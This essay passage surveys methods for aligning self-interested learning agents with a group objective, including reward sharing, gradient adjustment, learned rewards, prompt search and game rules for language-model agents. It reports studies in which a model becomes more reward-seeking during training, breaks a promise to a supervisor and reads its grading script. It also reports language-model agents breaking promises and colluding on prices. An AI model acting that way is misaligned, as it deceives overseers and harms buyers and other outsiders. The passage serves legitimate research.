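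The experimenters also changed the rewards during training in four ways: a gradual fivefold increase, a decline to about 2% of their original size, jumps to between 10 and 14 times the original, and shrinking oscillations. The first three hardly affected DRIVE. Its cooperation dipped under the oscillations when rewards came close to zero, but soon recovered. MATE held up only in Harvest with the gradual increase, and in some other cases it did worse than agents without incentives. LIO was stable with four agents in the Coin Game but became much less cooperative elsewhere. The experimenters did not retune the other methods after each change. The comparison is fair if rewards drift unpredictably, but less fair if a designer would notice the change and adjust the method.

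All these changes affected every agent equally. DRIVE compares rewards directly between agents, so an agent that earned more because it was better at its job could also receive a penalty. The method therefore suits agents in similar positions whose rewards use the same scale.

DRIVE also relies on agents to follow the exchange honestly. In the two-agent example, a defector that never reports its reward keeps the full 0, which is better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. A self-interested agent that could choose whether to take part would therefore defect and stay silent. DRIVE works when a designer can build the exchange into the agents' training or enforce it from outside, but agents belonging to strangers would have no reason to adopt it.

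## Using the group's score in training but not in the agents' goals

A designer who controls how the agents learn can use the group's score to decide how training changes each agent, and then let the agent act on whatever it sees. The designer doesn't have to pay the agents or tell them anything about W.

### Adjusting the learning steps

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient of a score is the direction in which small changes to the parameters would raise that score fastest. A self-interested learner repeatedly takes small steps along the gradient of its own return, but the designer can change the direction of those steps.

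Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, propose a method called Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA). They work with losses, which are returns with the sign reversed, so training moves the parameters against this combined gradient:

g_W + λ(g_u + H g_W).

Here g_W contains the gradients of the group's loss with respect to each agent's parameters, and g_u contains the gradients of each agent's own loss. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the group's loss and describes how g_W changes as the parameters change. The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment.

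Without the H term, each agent would learn as if its utility were W + λu_i. Moving against H g_W shrinks g_W, which leads towards points where g_W is zero. These include troughs of W as well as peaks. AgA therefore recalculates the sign of λ at every step, using a rule meant to draw the agents towards peaks and away from troughs. But λ also multiplies g_u, so when λ is negative, an agent moves against its own interest.

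This can happen even in a public goods game where two agents have 1 unit each and the multiplier is 1.5. Contributing a unit costs the giver 0.25 and adds 0.5 to the group total. If the parameters were the contributions themselves, W would rise at a constant rate, H would be zero, and the rule would set λ to zero. The agents would then just follow the gradient of W.

Suppose instead that each agent has one parameter, which sets its contribution through an S-shaped (logistic) curve. When both agents contribute 0.2, the group total pushes each parameter up at a rate of 0.08, and the agent's own return pushes it down at 0.04. The H term is tiny, but it makes λ negative. With a strength of 1, AgA adds the 0.04 instead of subtracting it, and the parameter rises at about 0.12. Contributions grow faster than they would if the agents followed W alone, because the adjustment has reversed their self-interest.

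Li and colleagues ran 50 trials of this game, each with up to 100 steps. The best possible total is 3. The total averaged 2.32 when agents followed their own returns, 2.81 when they followed W, and 2.90 when they used AgA.

They also tested AgA with five agents in Harvest, the apple-picking game, and in Cleanup, a related game. Agents in Cleanup earn rewards by picking apples, but the apples stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. AgA averaged a group total of 105 in Cleanup, about 56% more than the next best method. In Harvest, its average was about 34 higher than the next best method's. The agents exchanged information about their rewards during training so that the algorithm could calculate both gradients, but each agent saw only the area around itself when acting.

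These scores come from three runs per game. The group objective in both games also included a term for equality, and the agents trained on their own returns had separate networks while the others shared one, so AgA differs from purely self-interested training in more than the adjustment. The theory behind the sign rule covers only very small values of λ, but AgA's main results used a λ of 100. At that value, the adjustment can easily outweigh the group gradient it modifies.

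### Protecting individual returns

Training on the group's score can leave one agent doing all the cleaning while another picks the apples. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) introduces FCGrad, a method meant to prevent this. Each agent calculates the gradients of its own return and of the group's average return. If the two don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted average of them.

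If the two gradients conflict, an agent earning less than the average follows its own gradient, after removing the part that would lower the group's return. An agent earning more than the average follows the group's gradient, after removing the part that would lower its own return.

For example, suppose an agent has two parameters with these effects:

| Change | Own return | Group average |
|---|---|---|
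| Raise parameter 1 by 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Raise parameter 2 by 1 | 0 | +1 |

An agent that is behind raises both parameters by ½, which adds ½ to its own return and leaves the group's average return unchanged. An agent that is ahead raises only parameter 2, which adds 1 to the group's average return without lowering its own.

FCGrad can help only where an agent can benefit itself or the group without harming the other. The public goods game offers no such opportunities if each agent has only one parameter. Any change that helps the group then hurts the agent, so removing the conflicting part of the update leaves nothing, and the agents stay where they started.

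Kim and Sycara prove that a sufficiently small step by one agent never lowers that agent's return or the group's. But the proof considers only one agent's step at a time, and when all the agents are learning, one agent's step can still lower another's return. They also prove that every agent's return converges to the group average if conflicts keep recurring for as long as there is a gap, a condition they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

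Equal returns can also lower the group's total. In one of their games, 15 of every 16 coins are green and one is red. An agent gains 1 for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If each agent takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 and the red agent 1, for a total of 16. If the agents collect every coin, they can earn equal amounts only if the red agent takes 3.5 of the green ones on average. Each then earns 4.5, and the total falls to 9. FCGrad produced almost equal returns in this game, so a designer who cares only about the total would not want its result.

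The trade-off was smaller in Cleanup. With four agents, some of which started closer to the apples, FCGrad's average return was comparable to that of agents trained on the group's return. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.22, compared with 0.56 for those agents. In Harvest, FCGrad had the highest average return of the methods tested. As with AgA, the agents shared rewards during training but acted only on what they could see.

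AgA struggled to learn in this version of Cleanup, although it had easily beaten the other methods in tests by Li and colleagues. The experiments used different numbers of agents, starting positions and software, so the results don't contradict each other. But each method did best in experiments run by its inventors, which is a reason not to rely on either ranking.

### Learning a reward from judgements of whole episodes

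Sometimes a designer can't write down a reward for each action but can tell which of two finished episodes went better. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), a method that turns such judgements into rewards.

The agents play complete episodes, and a judge ranks pairs of them. A reward model, shared by all the agents, predicts a reward from one agent's observation and action. If the predicted rewards add up to s₁ in one episode and s₂ in another, the model's estimate of the probability that the judge prefers the first is

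e^{s₁} / (e^{s₁} + e^{s₂}).

For example, totals of 3 and 2 give 73%. Training adjusts the model to match the judge's choices, and each agent learns to maximise its own predicted reward. W affects training only through the judge's comparisons. When an agent acts, it sees its own part of the map. A second version of MARP compares individual agents' records instead of whole episodes, and labels each record with its episode's ranking.

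Unlike a difference utility, this reward requires no formula for W and no reruns with an agent removed. But it doesn't guarantee that an agent gains only when the group does. The comparisons constrain only the sum of the predicted rewards, so many ways of dividing the credit fit them equally well. If agents in good episodes also happened to walk along walls, the model could learn to reward that.

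Caftory and colleagues tested MARP in Harvest with five agents, which could temporarily remove one another from the game. Agents trained on their own apples with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, overharvested and never recovered. With a judge that preferred episodes with more apples, both versions of MARP led to lasting restraint.

The version that compared whole episodes learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four others around it. This makes sense because apples regrow faster near other apples. The version that compared single agents' records showed no significant difference between the two rewards, yet its agents did about as well, so this difference can't fully explain MARP's success.

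The designer can change the objective by changing how the judge ranks episodes. When the judge ranked them only by the number of apples, equality steadily declined under the single-record version. When it ranked them by efficiency multiplied by equality, both versions ended with high equality and no loss of efficiency.

The evidence is limited to this one game, in which the agents were similar and a formula replaced human judges, who would be less consistent. The main comparison is with agents rewarded for their own apples, so it doesn't show whether MARP is better than giving every agent the group's score. Self-interest may not fully explain why the PPO agents failed, because agents trained on the same selfish reward with an older algorithm eventually learned some restraint.

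Training can also tune the weights in an agent's existing reward. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent has its own weights for the team's several objectives. The algorithm estimates how changing an agent's weights would alter its next learning step, and how that step would affect the team's performance. It then adjusts the weights to improve that performance. These agents already belong to a cooperative team, so the method divides up a shared task and does not have to overcome opposing interests.

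### Searching over prompts, feedback and tools

A designer can also leave a language model's parameters unchanged and search for better instructions and tools to give it. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses a second language model for this search. An inner model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a program that controls every agent in a game. An outer model, Claude Opus 4.6, acts as a researcher and is given W.

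The inner model writes a program, sees how it performs in several games, and revises it, usually two or three times in all. An evaluation script then scores the final program by W in games that the inner model has not seen. The researcher edits the inner model's prompt, its feedback, its library of helper functions or the number of revisions, but cannot change the game or the scoring. The cycle then repeats. The researcher keeps an edit if it raises the score and otherwise goes back to the previous version. Over 12 runs, the researcher kept 47 edits and discarded 46.

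The original prompt tells the inner model to maximise per-agent reward. This amounts to maximising the group total, even though it sounds self-interested, because one program runs all the agents and the feedback gives their average reward. Gallego points out that the resulting cooperation is joint planning, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

Gallego tried two versions of W in Cleanup with ten agents: the total reward per time step and the return of the worst-off agent. When W was the total, the researcher added functions for counting the waste in the river to the information it gave the inner model, and the resulting programs assigned some agents to permanent cleaning duty. When W was the worst-off agent's return, the researcher instead added an explicit way of sharing the cleaning in all four runs. Three runs used a rota, and in the fourth all the agents switched to cleaning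 together when the river became too dirty. The researcher's own instructions did not mention a rota.

In one of the worst-off runs, the researcher also rewrote the prompt to state that the inner model's goal was to maximise the lowest return, and added a warning that appeared whenever that return fell below zero. The search could have kept W hidden but ended up disclosing it, presumably because an inner model that follows instructions writes better programs when its prompt states the goal.

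The table gives average results for Cleanup, including a rival method that improves only the prompt.

| Set-up | Gemini: total per step | Gemini: worst-off agent | Sonnet: total per step | Sonnet: worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and tools | 1.93 | −159 | 0.86 | −151 |
| Prompt-only search for a high total | 1.34 | −149 | 1.04 | −164 |
| Prompt-only search for a high minimum | 1.76 | 143 | −0.63 | −147 |
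| Researcher seeking a high total | 3.20 | −211 | 3.12 | −196 |
| Researcher seeking a high minimum | 3.16 | 290 | 2.57 | 179 |

A total of 3.20 per step means the average agent earned 320 over the 1,000 steps of a game, but the worst-off agent lost 211. With Gemini, sharing the cleaning removed almost all of this inequality and lowered the total by only 1%, but with Sonnet it lowered the total by 18%. In a second game, where agents picked apples but had nothing to clean, seeking a high total was enough to produce nearly equal returns.

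Half of the discarded edits failed because the researcher gave too many hints, sent too much feedback or asked for too many revisions. With a much smaller inner model, Gemma 4 26B, the researcher reached a higher total (W) when it sought a high minimum (1.71) than when it sought a high total (0.87), though it ran each search only once.

### Whether the agents are still self-interested

After training with AgA or FCGrad, an agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of its own return and the group's, so "it maximises u_i" no longer describes the agent well. MARP agents are still self-interested in the technical sense, but the utility they maximise comes from the designer's judgements. The agents in Gallego's games have no separate interests, because one program makes all their choices.

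These methods therefore suit a designer who trains every agent and controls what happens to them afterwards. If the agents kept learning from their own rewards after that training, they could unlearn the cooperation. For example, an agent whose turn it is to clean the river would earn more by picking apples and leaving the cleaning to the others.

### Whether the agents learn the objective anyway

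A small network that sees only a patch of a map can learn habits that raise W without any concept of being scored. But a language model has learned a great deal about how developers train AI systems, and it may form beliefs about what its own training rewards.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models act on such beliefs. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary use because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model that does what the developers want.

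To separate the two, the researchers further trained copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and the developer's leadership prefers another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If each copy adopts the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences over the leadership's. The method worked fairly well on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the developer's leadership.

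They then applied it to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model favored the grader over users, leadership and a fictional law more at later stages. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less between stages.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

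| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Because the invented documents supplied the later model's beliefs about its grader, these experiments show that the model acted on those beliefs, but not that it could have worked out the grader's criteria by itself. There is some evidence that models try to do so, since o3 models from this run searched for or read the grading script in up to a third of attempts in certain tests.

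Højmark and colleagues tested individual models, mostly on short coding tasks, and no grader scored a collective result. They acknowledge that their evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run. Still, their findings suggest a way that training on W could disclose it to the agents. A model that correctly concluded that its grader scores the group might cooperate without anyone telling it to. But it might stop cooperating if it came to think that the grader scored only its own work, or that nobody was scoring it. It could also exploit anything the score left out, even something it knew the designer cared about.

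Researchers could test this by training a group of language models on W and then using invented documents to convince them that the grader scores each agent separately. If the models then cooperated less, their cooperation would depend at least partly on their beliefs about the grader.

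## Changing the rules and information around language-model agents

Many designers use finished models that they cannot retrain. They can still change the rules of the game or what the agents see, without changing a model's weights or stated goal. The designer uses its knowledge of W to choose the rules, and the agents only need to respond to them out of self-interest.

### One dilemma under different rules

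Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare several such rules. One of their games is this prisoner's dilemma:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | u_1 | u_2 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2, whatever the other agent does. Both therefore defect, and the group gets 2 out of a possible 4.

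Letting the agents talk first does not change this. If agent 2 promises to cooperate and agent 1 believes it, agent 1 still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on non-binding promises in six one-shot games. The experimenters assigned each model a public promise, showed it the other players' promises and let it act in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases on average. They might have taken promises they chose themselves more seriously, and some of the broken promises did the group no harm.

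**Repetition** gives each agent a reason to cooperate, because defecting now loses the other agent's cooperation later. Suppose that after every round the agents play again with probability δ, and that each cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates expects 2/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects now gets 3, followed by 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.8, cooperating brings 10 and defecting brings 7. This works only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round because there would be no later cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they would also defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

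**Reputation** extends the idea to agents that change partners every round. A cheated agent can't retaliate itself, but later partners can look up the cheat's record and defect against it. If they do, the calculation is the same as for repetition. However, an agent that defects to punish a cheat gets a defection on its own record, so later partners also need to know how the punished agent had behaved to tell punishment from cheating.

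**Binding contracts** change the payoffs. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector brings 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from also defecting. Cooperation is therefore best whatever the other agent does, and when both cooperate, no money changes hands. Any payment above 1 has this effect. The designer could also impose a fine of more than 1 for defecting or pay a subsidy of more than 1 for cooperating.

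A promise of payment from only one side is less effective. If agent 1 promises agent 2 a payment of 1.5 for cooperating, agent 2 cooperates but agent 1 still defects. Each ends up with 1.5, so the total is 3 instead of 4.

**A mediator** can act for any agent that delegates its choice. Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, but defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. An agent's payoffs are then:

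| Agent's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the other agent delegates too. This holds only if the mediator defects for an agent that delegates alone. If it cooperated instead, the other agent could defect without delegating and get a payoff of 3.

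Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, contracts and mediation can each make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. For rules that depend on future rounds, this holds as long as those rounds are likely enough. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because if the other agent always defects, an agent gains nothing by cooperating first or delegating to a mediator, and a contract that only one agent signs has no effect. A compulsory fine would remove the mutual-defection equilibrium.

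### Which rules worked for language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested these rules on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money to a partner who may keep the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers ran every combination of models three times.

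With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the previous three rounds. With contracts and mediation, the designer supplied only the procedure. The self-interested agents each proposed terms, and the group voted on them.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

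| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Average of four games | Average after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own partners shown | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' actions only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
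| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts probably did best because they leave agents the least to work out. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing an agent's best choice whatever the others did. In a repeated game, an agent has to predict how the others will react, and with three players it can't punish a free-rider by withholding its contribution without also hurting the player who contributed. Mediation did worse mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

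The models did not use reputation as the theory requires. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, and less often against partners who had just cooperated. But they cooperated more with partners who had no record than with partners who had just cooperated. Showing them the histories of their partners' partners lowered the score, perhaps because the histories became long and hard to follow, even though this information should have helped them tell punishment from cheating.

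The switching simulation is encouraging because selection usually works against cooperation. Without any special rule, users abandoned GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and payoffs fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperated with one another earned more and spread. Users in the simulation could choose only among these six models, so it doesn't show that the rules would withstand an agent built to exploit them. Repetition can also fail among identical agents. Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, and all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

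A contract can raise the group's total payoff and still leave some agents worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets when everybody does. Scores varied widely between runs for both models. Still, a designer who cares about individual agents would need to check the contracts they sign. The experiment also assumed that somebody enforces every contract perfectly and for free.

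### Why another benchmark ranks contracts last

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse for contracts. Their benchmark has 1,535 scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a public database of AI risks. Each scenario puts two decision-makers in one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The score is the share of scenarios in which the two choices give the highest total payoff.

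The experimenters tested five interventions on six models by adding a short passage, in four different wordings, to each story. The average score was 0.62 without any intervention. All five raised it, with gains ranging from 0.03 for contracts to 0.31 for a mediator.

The two studies use the same names for very different things. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, a contract changed the payoffs of everyone who signed it. The contract passage that Cobben and colleagues used only described the other party's legal commitment to a certain action, and did not bind the agent reading it. In a prisoner's dilemma, learning that the other side must cooperate gives an agent no reason to do the same, since defecting still yields 3 instead of 2.

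In Chicken, such news can do harm. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. A driver who learns that the other will swerve does best by going straight, but both drivers received this news, so both had a reason to go straight. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with the contract passage, and to 26% with a passage in which the other party only stated its intention.

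The mediator only recommended an action to each agent and did not act on anyone's behalf. It recommended each agent's part in the outcome that maximised the product of the two sides' gains, which in most scenarios also has the highest total. Such advice is closer to disclosure than to a change of rules, because each agent learns what the designer wants it to do, though not why. A strictly self-interested agent in a prisoner's dilemma would ignore the advice. The large gain from mediation shows that these models often follow advice from a respected source, so the gain might shrink with agents that pursue their own payoffs more single-mindedly.

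The contract and message passages named only the other party's action, while the passages about penalties and payments also named the action the reader should take. Only the contract and message passages made models more likely to end up at an equilibrium, as we would expect if models were responding to what they thought the other side would do.

The penalty passage is the closest equivalent to the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested. According to the passage, both parties had signed an agreement and would lose money by breaking it. But it included no amounts, so nobody can calculate whether the penalty was large enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

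The starting points also differed. Without help, models in the stories reached the best total in 62% of cases, partly because they reasoned about public safety and other people. When Cobben and colleagues reduced the prisoner's dilemma scenarios to bare payoffs, models reached mutual defection in 91% of cases on average. The results of Tewolde and colleagues are therefore the better guide to how rules affect agents that pursue their own scores.

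### Choosing who observes whom

A designer who cannot change the payoffs or supply a mediator may still control what agents can see. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, studied this with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The copies played six games of 20 rounds each, across 1,080 runs, and could not send messages. By default, each saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the size of the common pool.

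A manager could then add links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. With ten agents, there are 90 possible links. The table shows the group total with no links and with all 90. Later rounds count slightly less than earlier ones in these totals, and the scales differ between games.

| Game | No links | All links |
|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option that may pay everyone more | 1,823 | 2,031 |
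| Choosing numbers that should add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt, which succeeds only if all ten join | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods that pay only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| A bar that is unpleasant when crowded | 192 | 125 |

More observation helped in the first two games, where an agent's own interest broadly agrees with the group's. The stag hunt showed no clear trend across the numbers of links tested. In the last three games, where private and group interests conflict, more observation hurt overall, though not steadily. In the threshold game, for example, the total fell with 40 links, almost recovered with 70 and was lowest with all 90.

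The public goods group did best when no agent could see any other. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned 5 to the group but only 0.5 to its giver. The totals imply average contributions of about 66% of tokens with no links between agents and about 29% with all possible links, with early rounds weighted more heavily.

Ilami and Heydari explain these effects with a simple model of imitation. If a_i is an agent's current action, its next action is

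(1 − η − κ)a_i + κ(average action of the agents it observes) + ηθ*.

Here κ is the strength of imitation, θ* is the action towards which feedback from the game pulls the agent, and η is the strength of that pull. More links let a common behaviour spread further, which helps only if the behaviour is good for the group. Records of individual choices support the idea that agents respond to what they see. In five games, agents moved towards the actions of those they observed, but in the bar game they moved away.

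However, this formula cannot by itself explain the fall in contributions. Suppose two agents contribute 16 and 4 tokens, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other. They then contribute 13 and 7, and the total is still 20. For the same reason, if all ten agents observe one another, the formula predicts the same average contribution as if none of them did. One possible cause of the fall is that agents copy low contributors more readily than high ones, because none wants to be the only one giving.

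The arrangement of links also mattered in the three games with conflicting interests. With 40 links, the worst network in all three was a "barbell", two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Its total was 13% to 33% below the best network's. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settled into its own poor pattern of play. In the stag hunt and the number game, the choice of network made no significant difference.

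The main limit is that all ten agents were copies of one small model from 2024. They contributed 66% of their tokens when they could not see one another, so they were not strictly maximising their own payoff. They could also read in the prompt that the group earns more when contributions are high, so the group's interest was not entirely hidden. A more selfish model might contribute nothing from the start, in which case observation could hardly lower contributions. A more capable one might use what it saw to punish free-riders. Repetition worked that way for the stronger models Tewolde and colleagues tested, and it depends on agents seeing one another's past actions.

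### When cooperation is collusion

The same tools can help agents cooperate against everyone outside their group. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10, resold it, and tried to maximise its own profit. A seller can usually win customers by slightly undercutting the others, so competition should push prices down towards 10. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

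Matching prices do not prove collusion on their own, because competing sellers also end up with similar prices. The test is whether prices stay well above cost, and Anthropic does not report the prices or profits. A public board could still support high prices without any messages. If sellers can see that a rival has undercut them, they can respond in the next round, which makes undercutting less attractive, just as the threat of future defection protects cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

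Whether a designer should welcome this depends on who is included in W. Suppose 100 buyers each want one item, which is worth 20 to half of them and 14 to the other half.

| Price | Items sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| 15 | 50 | 250 | 250 | 500 |

If W is the sellers' total profit, the higher price is a success, and a designer would want rules that help the sellers keep to it. But the sellers' gain of 250 costs the buyers 450, so if W includes the buyers, the designer wants the sellers to keep undercutting one another. The designer could close the sellers' private channel or delay when they see one another's prices. Hiding prices altogether could backfire, because buyers need them to find the cheapest seller.
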